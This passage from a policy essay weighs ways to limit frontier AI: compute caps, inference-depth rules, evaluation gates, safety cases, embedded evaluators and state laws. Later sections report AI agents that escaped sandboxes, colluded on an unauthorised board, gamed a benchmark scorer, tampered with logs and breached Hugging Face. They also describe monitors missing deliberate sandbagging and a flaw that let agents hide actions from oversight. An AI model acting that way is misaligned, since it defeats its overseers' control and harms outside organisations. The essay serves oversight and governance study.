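where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token and about four when training corrects the error. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations). Anyone with those two figures could have worked this out before training began, when nobody knew what the model would be able to do.

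Training computation appeals to rule-makers partly because, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, and outsiders can verify it. They consider it the most suitable measure at present for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, which is a more modest task than deciding which models to forbid.

Computation on this scale is also scarce. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) compares it to enriched uranium. ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures nearly all the chips. The RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card of the time, would need about 960 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. A government could therefore enforce a limit through a few large companies and leave most computer users alone.

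### Thresholds that trigger duties

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first working example of a threshold of this kind, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump later revoked the order. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

Three later laws also set thresholds on training computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at 10²⁶. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below the American ones. Developers who exceed a threshold take on duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but none of these laws forbids a larger training run.

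The European threshold can also be overridden for a particular model. A developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the law covers, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model that has them. These corrections make an imprecise measure tolerable. A threshold that wrongly includes a harmless model only makes its developer do some unnecessary assessments, whereas a cap with the same error prohibits anyone from building the model.

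### Aguirre's hard caps

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes forbidding AI systems that exceed either of two limits, one on the computation used to train a model and one on the speed at which it runs. Both limits appear in *Keep the Future Human*, the 2025 version of his essay, which includes the chapter "How to not build AGI."

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
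| Cap on training | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Cap on running speed | 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Registration or reporting from | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

The training cap proposed in 2025 was higher than the total computation used to train any model that existed at the time. Systems above either the training cap or the inference cap would remain illegal until countries agreed to lift that cap.

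The speed cap changed much more. In 2024, Aguirre wanted the most capable general systems to run at roughly human speed, so that people could follow what they were doing. He estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to keep up with human thought, which he put at about seven tokens per second. The 2025 cap is 10,000 times as high. By his conversion, it equals a cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips, which would reach the training cap in 116 days. A cap that high restricts the largest clusters but does little to keep a system near human speed.

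Even the 2024 cap may have been looser than he intended. His estimate uses a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs only about 0.8 trillion, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, it could write more than 12,000 tokens per second, over 1,700 times the speed of human thought. Some of the discrepancy may come from counting a cluster's rated speed rather than the operations it performs, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A law would have to specify whether it limits rated speed or operations performed.

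Under the method in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model's training computation includes data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any larger model that supplied its data. If a developer trains a large model with 9 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses 2 × 10²⁶ more to distil it into a smaller one, the smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁷, which is over the cap.

This closes an obvious loophole but leaves others. The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input and excludes trial models that people have discarded. A developer could train 50 models with 9 × 10²⁶ operations each, have its staff choose the best, and still comply after using 4.5 × 10²⁸ operations in total.

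Aguirre relies on security features built into the chips to enforce the caps. A chip could block connections to chips that aren't on an approved list, or stop working when it has used up a licensed amount of computation. It could also prove roughly where it is. If a chip answers a signed message within a millisecond, it must be within 150 km of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

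### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

The earlier example of a capped developer assumed that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. More generally, suppose the requirement falls by a factor of *g* every year. A developer who uses *C* operations after *t* years then gets the result that would have taken

*C* × *g*ᵗ

operations at the start. This is the run's effective computation. If algorithms need three times less computation each year, a fixed cap permits 27 times as much effective computation after three years (3³). If they need six times less, it permits 216 times as much (6³). The table applies this to the 10²⁷ cap.

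| Yearly improvement | Effective computation after three years | Cap needed by then to stay at the original level | Time until the cap permits ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 16 times the original | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

The first row uses an estimate for image recognition that Aguirre cites. He accepts that if the same rate held for the most capable systems, a fixed limit would not stay useful for long.

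The 95% interval of the Epoch estimate mentioned earlier runs from a 1.8-fold to a 6.3-fold yearly improvement in pre-training efficiency, so after three years a fixed cap would permit between 6 and 256 times as much effective computation. The estimate excludes any gains from later stages of training.

A regulator could lower the cap on a schedule to offset gains in algorithmic efficiency, but would probably choose the wrong rate. Suppose it divides the cap by three every year. If efficiency actually rises sixfold a year, developers will be allowed eight times the original effective computation after three years (216/27). If efficiency rises only 1.8-fold a year, the regulator will have unintentionally tightened the limit almost fivefold over the same period.

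Lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce. A 90-day run that reaches 10²⁷ operations needs about 129,000 H100 chips at full speed, while one that reaches 4.6 × 10²⁴ needs only about 600, by Aguirre's conversion. Inspectors would have to monitor many more, much smaller clusters. The price of the same chip performance also falls by about 30% a year, according to a study that Aguirre cites. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, this would reduce the cost of a result from $1 billion today to about $13 million in three years.

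Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, point out that falling costs let more developers reproduce existing capabilities and let the largest investors stay ahead by using the savings to develop new ones. Under a cap, leaders would still benefit from better algorithms, but they could no longer stay ahead by using more computation on each model. Smaller developers would find it easier to catch up, so a regulator might end up with many companies at the limit instead of a few.

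The cap might change how quickly efficiency improves. Developers who cannot use more computation have a stronger reason to use it efficiently, and some techniques that they neglected while chips were plentiful might work at any scale. If a government held the cap for three years while efficiency tripled each year, then raised it tenfold, effective computation could reach 270 times its original level almost at once. But the cap could also slow improvement, because finding better methods takes experiments that need computation.

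In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much computation these experiments need. He catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the total operations and the hardware speed used to develop each. For the improvements that took significant resources, the requirements doubled every year. Even so, he doubts that caps on computation alone would slow innovation much. A cap meant to last would therefore probably need the limits on research discussed earlier.

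### Limits on shares and on buildings

These weaknesses support Leicht's warning that input limits look easy to game. A developer that stays below a training cap can still choose among many trial models, improve its data, or use more computation when the model runs.

AI Futures Project suggests regulating how companies divide their computation instead of how much each model receives. A company might have to use at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. It would publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions, so any capabilities work disguised as safety research would help its competitors too. AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work.

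Auditors could check these shares without knowing how much computation is dangerous. But a customer could use its share to generate training data and sell it to the company, or the company could train on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would forbid both, with inspectors inside the company and protection for whistleblowers. A fixed share also allows the computation used for capabilities to grow. If a company's total computation quadruples, its 5% for capabilities equals 20% of the earlier total.

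A moratorium on building data centres would be a cruder limit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for one, which Leicht opposes in *Press Play To Continue* as part of a broader case against pausing AI. A moratorium would slow the overall growth of computing power, but it wouldn't stop a company from using all its existing chips for one training run.

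Leicht told ChinaTalk in August 2026 that he is more open to a coordinated slowdown that moves some computation from training to running models for customers. That would probably slow the development of new models. But a finished model can often do more when it computes for longer, so computation moved out of training can still make AI systems more capable.

### What inference depth means

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of successive steps before it produces the next token. When the model writes out its reasoning, each new token can build on the previous ones, so longer reasoning allows more successive steps.

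In the strict sense, inference depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens reaches a depth of about a million. If it writes 100 separate answers of 100 tokens at the same time, the token count is the same but the depth is only 10,000. A limit on depth alone would allow any number of these parallel attempts. In the earlier example, 20 attempts raised the chance of success from 5% to 64%, so a workable rule also has to limit total computation per task.

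William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), proved how much a transformer can gain, in principle, from writing out its reasoning before it answers. Under standard simplifying assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that simple counting and logic circuits can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Most specialists believe, though nobody has proved, that such a transformer cannot do some tasks that sound easy, such as tracking five balls through a long series of swaps.

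With written reasoning, the model can write down the new order after each swap and continue from there. If the number of reasoning steps can grow as some power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, a transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as some power of that length. These include sorting a list and finding the shortest route on a map.

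These theorems concern what a transformer could do with ideal parameters, which training may not find. They also describe inputs that grow without limit. A cap of 50,000 tokens would formally return a model to the weaker class, because the cap does not grow with the input. But the model could still follow thousands of swaps, which is more than most tasks require. The theorems therefore explain why depth matters but do not help a regulator choose a cap.

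### A possible rule

A bound on inference depth could set four limits for each task. The values here are only illustrations.

| Quantity | Limit per task | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50,000 | Reasoning and answers, added up across every model involved |
| Agent steps | 200 | Each use of a tool counts as one step |
| Nested calls | Two levels | A model may call a second model, which may call a third |
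| Running time | Two hours | From the request to the final answer, including any programs the models start |

How tokens are counted matters as much as the size of the cap. Suppose each model call may make 20 further calls, and every call gets its own 50,000 tokens. Two levels of nesting then allow 421 calls (1 + 20 + 400) and about 21 million tokens. If all the calls share one allowance, the total stays at 50,000 tokens.

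Two assessors with the same logs would nearly always agree on whether a system had kept to these limits. The limits are much less reliable for restricting ability, because a user can split a long project into 20 tasks and paste the notes from each into the next, bringing the total to a million tokens. A regulator could count all the earlier work that went into an answer, as Aguirre's method does, but someone would then have to decide when a person's own contribution is large enough to begin a new task.

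A developer can also move reasoning from inference into training. It could have a model solve a million problems with 20,000 tokens of reasoning each, then train a new version to give the answers directly. The new version might need only a few hundred tokens on similar problems, though it probably wouldn't do as well on unfamiliar ones. The extra computation would barely count against a cap on training. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, generating those 20 billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²² operations, or 0.0016% of Aguirre's 2025 cap.

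A cap on written tokens might make models harder to supervise, because it gives developers a reason to build models with more layers or to let them reason in internal states that people can't read. Safety staff would then lose some of the written reasoning they now monitor. AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants regulation to encourage companies to keep long chains of reasoning readable, even if this makes models less efficient.

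A regulator can do very little about models with open weights. Anyone who has downloaded one can remove the software limits and run it for as long as they can pay for the computing. Metering built into chips might catch the largest users, but it wouldn't help with models that run on hardware below the metering threshold.

### One model with two harnesses

Limiting how long a model may reason does not by itself determine what it can do, because much depends on the harness. ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the nonprofit ARC Prize, shows this unusually clearly. The model plays simple turn-based games, all of which people can solve, and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

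ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward from turn to turn. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's internal reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

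| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the top row, where Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning effort set to none in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. A regulator who allowed only the lowest effort setting would have barely affected a user with the better harness.

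Even at "None", the model did successive computation, because it took many turns and each could build on the last. A limit on total agent steps might therefore have mattered where a limit on reasoning per turn did not. A limit on tokens would probably have hurt the weaker harness more. On the runs that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

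OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

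The makers of another harness, Strands Agents, claim 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's comparison because it is a vendor's claim about its own product and the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

A harness can also let a model do work outside its own network. In a separate setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. A program of a few hundred tokens can carry out billions of steps, so a cap on tokens would miss nearly all of this computation. A cap on running time would catch some of it.

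Aguirre anticipated part of the problem in 2024, when he conceded that enough carefully connected networks might together become superhuman even if each stayed below its cap. His 2025 cap therefore counts everything that goes into an output, including the training of every network involved. But Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* also recommends systems that are highly capable as a whole although no single part is, provided people can follow how the parts work together. Under that approach, safety depends on the design of the whole system, which a count of operations does little to measure.

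### How scores rise with more computation

In the Standard harness results for Astra, each increase in reasoning effort from low to maximum added fewer points than the one before (21, 16, 4.5 and 3.4). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this flattening as typical. But the run with no reasoning effort scored higher than the low-effort run, and the highest-scoring run cost the least. Neither the effort setting nor the amount spent would have been a reliable measure of ability.

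Scores on puzzle games level off as models use more tokens, but on AISI's simulated corporate network, performance kept improving up to 100 million tokens. Long attacks may benefit more from extra tokens because each stage gives the model new information. A cap set where puzzle-game scores level off could be far too low for a useful programming agent, or far too high to prevent a cyberattack.

### Where a limit on depth could still help

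A limit on inference depth is more useful where one organisation controls the model, the harness and the logs, most clearly in tests. If testers fix the number of tokens and steps, the running time and the tools, they can compare models fairly and repeat the test later. ARC Prize now reports results for both of its harnesses and labels them separately.

Under a release gate, a company whose model was tested with up to 100 million tokens per task could not offer customers a larger allowance, or a much more capable harness, without another test. The company could enforce this on its own servers. Customers might still get around the limit by splitting their tasks, so testers should try that too. The developer of an open-weight model cannot promise that users will stay within the tested conditions, so testers would have to use the largest budget that an attacker could plausibly afford.

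Inside a company, a limit could require agents to stop for review before they have done more than people can check. An agent that writes 100 tokens per second for eight hours produces 2.9 million tokens. At Aguirre's seven tokens per second, a person would need about 114 hours to read them. If the company wanted someone to read everything and allowed an hour for each review, the agent would have to stop after about 25,000 tokens, or just over four minutes of work. Few companies would accept that for ordinary programming, but companies might accept it for an agent that can change training code or start training runs.

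## At which stage a gate applies, and who decides

A limit that makes an agent pause for review takes effect once a model is working inside a company. Developers and governments can also put a gate earlier, before or during training, or later, before release. An earlier gate leaves less time for harm, but the people deciding know less about the model.

### The evidence available at each stage

| Stage of the gate | What the decider can know | What may already have gone wrong |
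|---|---|---|
| Before training | The planned computation and data, test results for the previous model, and the state of the company's security | Nothing involving the new model |
| During training | Test results for checkpoints, records of how the model behaved on training tasks, and monitoring alerts | The model may have attacked systems within its reach, or someone may have stolen a checkpoint |
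| Before internal deployment | Test results for the finished model | The same, plus any accident during the tests |
| Before release | All of the above, plus records of the model's work for staff | The model may also have sabotaged its successor or greatly sped up its development |

Anyone deciding before training can only predict what the model will be like, and many of those predictions will be wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 planned models would turn out to be dangerous, and an assessor who sees only the plans flags half of the dangerous models and a fifth of the harmless ones. The assessor would flag 21.5 plans on average, of which only 2.5 (12%) would have produced a dangerous model. If a test of finished models flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones, about half of the models it flags are dangerous (4.5 of 9.25). With numbers like these, whoever decides before training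 would do better to require precautions, such as stronger protection against theft, than to forbid runs outright.

Waiting for better evidence makes it harder to refuse approval, because by then the company has paid for the training and may have promised the model to customers. A gate before release is still necessary, because release gives outsiders their first chance to misuse the model, and nobody can recall published weights.

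### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, partly with ExploitGym, the benchmark that requires complete attacks. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated environment it was not supposed to leave. OpenAI says the models, running with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

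OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least one agent refused to take part after judging another's actions malicious.

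Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

There were earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's technical report describes agents using a shared software service to communicate in May and compromising it in early July, which caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. A gate that halted all similar tests after any unexplained breach, until someone found the cause, might have prevented the July attack.

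A gate on release alone could not have prevented it, because OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about testing only a model's final version. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

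A gate before internal deployment might not have helped either, because the agents did the damage during the kind of test such a gate requires. Dangerous-capability evaluations therefore need their own gate. Before testers switch off a model's safeguards, someone should have to show that the sandbox will contain a model at least as capable as the one they are about to test.

### Safety cases for training runs

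In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier reinforcement-learning run may continue. This puts the gate inside training, at the stage where a model starts to act. The model may use tools for hours and get high grades for cheating that the grader doesn't detect.

A safety case for such a run would have to specify the step it covers, such as two more weeks of training without internet access. It would also have to explain why that step is safe, give evidence, and list findings that would invalidate the argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer could use. The developer might argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it had the opportunity.

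Apollo Research has agreed to assess four claims at OpenAI about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. OpenAI describes this and similar assessments as complementing its safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the four claims in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), on his blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How it could be wrong |
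|---|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | Training data, grades, and records of changes made during the run | A grader rewarded cheating, and nobody noticed |
| Demanding tests do not bring out subversion | Results of deliberate attempts to provoke it | The model recognised the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion during internal use | Activity logs and monitoring alerts | Monitoring missed some uses |
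| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Trials in which a model tries to hide its intentions | The model can plan without writing its plan down |

The fourth claim can make up for weaknesses in the others, but only if monitoring works well. Suppose the evidence for the first three leaves a 10% chance that the model will attempt subversion. If monitors miss 20% of attempts, the chance of an undetected attempt is 2%. But when OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test and avoid detection, the monitor missed at least 89% of the deliberately wrong answers. With that miss rate, the chance of an undetected attempt would be about 9%, so monitoring would add hardly any assurance.

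Westover's objection that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model also applies during training. It is weaker for a short step in a well-isolated environment, because engineers can test the sandbox by attacking it, which is much easier than showing that the model would not try to escape. A developer could probably make a credible safety case for the next two weeks of a confined run well before it could make one for giving the same model access to its training code.

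### Amodei's other principles for legislation

Besides the waiting period, Amodei's November essay has four principles for a law covering frontier companies:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. They would also have to report serious incidents.
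- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Diario TI reports that regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside assessors access similar to an employee's, an arrangement modelled on banking supervision.
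- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would set capability thresholds. It could block the training or deployment of a model that exceeded them unless safety measures had improved to match.

Amodei's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block or reverse a release, an approach based on the US aviation regulator. The November version of the power to block is broader because it would also cover an internal research model like the one at OpenAI.

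Amodei proposes no values for the capability thresholds and suggests that a body such as CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, could set them. Leaving the numbers to an agency makes sense, since it can change them faster than Congress can amend a law. But the agency would have to measure both ability and safety, and decide how much safety each level of ability requires. Congress would also have to say what happens before the agency sets any thresholds, because a delay would mean no limit if the law allowed everything in the meantime, or a pause if it blocked everything.

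AI Futures Project would prefer a regime that limits risk directly. In its example, assessors would hold each company to less than a 1% risk per month of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. A constant 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), which few people would knowingly accept. Assessors would also struggle to tell 1% from 0.1%, and the group admits that the scheme may be hard to carry out well.

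Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, asked for less than Amodei's essay did. The Commerce Department could use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a federal court block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that ideas like pacing were too new for the company to have worked out whether they could become legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar for blocking a system.

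### Who could decide

| Decider | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | Greatest on its own models | None, since stopping costs it money | Immediate |
| A paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Weak if the company chooses and pays the auditor | Can refuse to sign, which matters only if a rule requires the signature |
| An embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's, if the company keeps its promise | High, but teams are small | Stronger without payment, though the company can end the access | None, apart from publishing a warning |
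| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Hard to recruit at public-sector salaries | Independent of the company but exposed to politics | As much as the law grants |

No single decider does well in every column, so a workable scheme would probably divide the work. An embedded evaluator could collect the evidence, and a regulator or court could make the decision. The company would still have to stop on its own initiative in an emergency, because only its staff can act within minutes.

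If companies choose their own auditors, the most lenient one may get most of the work. If one of ten auditors would approve anything, a company that can choose will hire that one every time, but with random assignment it would get that one only a tenth of the time. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's legislative framework would require companies to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and proposes a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping".

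A government assessor can also lack power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that makes a CAISI evaluation mandatory before release but doesn't let CAISI block the model. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release anyway, so the gate depends on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. The paper also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

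OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence relies on standards agreed among companies and gives the government no specific role, Diario TI reports. Companies have the technical knowledge to write such standards, but those that benefit from low standards would help set them. The proposal also gives outsiders no way to stop a company that ignores the agreed standards.

### How much access embedded evaluators have received

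Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September. He wanted them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Anthropic has come closest to keeping the promise. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company gave up the right to block METR's publications. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it finds a removal justified. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators at the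 lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

These terms did not prevent Anthropic from heavily redacting METR's November assessment. METR had seen the withheld evidence, so its access was not the main problem. The public had to rely on METR's description of that evidence, and a regulator without its own right to see it would have had to do the same.

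OpenAI began with tighter restrictions. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff and worked on devices that never left the building. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

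On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

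Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. He seems right, because OpenAI describes giving assessors access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. An evaluator restricted to one training run can judge it well and still miss a problem in the next one.

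Even with full access, there would be too few reviewers. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. If a company made 500 changes a week that deserved review, six people working 40 hours each would have less than half an hour for each change and no time for tests of their own.

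### What the law could stop in December 2026

| Law or agreement | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | No express power |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | No |

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require its developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in Europe, or withdraw or recall it from the European market. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need approval to release a model. A company could also train a dangerous model in the United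 States, use it there for research, and never offer it in Europe.

The American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so a published promise to pause has some legal force. The weakness is that each company decides what its framework promises, and Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on internal deployment.

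The RAISE Act imposes similar duties. New York's legislature passed an earlier version in 2025 that would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that prohibition. Illinois's law adds outside audits, which should make it harder for a company to misreport what it does. An auditor can expose a broken promise but cannot stop the company from going ahead. Amodei describes all three state laws as transparency legislation and argues that binding rules must now go further.

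In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which provides for independent evaluation. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling it. Amodei welcomed the accord, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that one company backing out of voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

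### Regulatory capture and unchecked officials

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, calls government approval of models a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where people queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for testing, China would win, and the result would be "pure regulatory capture". By that he means that established companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out.

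His worry about queues is reasonable. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. If a full test took three weeks and an agency could test only one model at a time, those four would occupy it for 12 weeks. A deadline would shorten the queue, but if models could go ahead untested once it passed, companies would benefit if the agency was short of staff. Congress could instead fund the agency according to the number of models it has to test and let it extend a deadline only if it published its reasons.

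Regulatory capture is a risk even when a rule has a good purpose. Ojha notes in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* that large companies can hire former regulators. They would also have the most influence over how the agency defined a test, even if the law exempted smaller companies, as Amodei proposes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus likely to concentrate power in a few companies, and to start with measures such as transparency and stronger government expertise.

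Brivael Le Pogam complains that nobody has explained how to control the officials who control the AI. This complaint applies most to the power to block. Amodei proposed in his earlier essay to limit this power to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those risks worse. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but didn't specify any. His November list includes national security, a much broader category that an administration could more easily use against a company it disliked.

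Requiring a court order, as in Anthropic's draft bill, would restrain officials, but a training run could finish before the court ruled. A law could instead let the regulator stop a run immediately for two weeks, after which the stop would lapse unless a judge extended it. METR and Redwood reached their main findings on the Hugging Face break-in after six days at OpenAI, so if inspectors got access on the first day, a judge could have some independent evidence before the two weeks ended.

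## What developers did when a limit came into play

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to stop or delay work several times in 2026, occasionally because of a threshold they had published but more often for other reasons. No court or regulator ordered the main pauses.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon brought back code execution in a more restricted form, then checked the remaining workloads one by one before letting them resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

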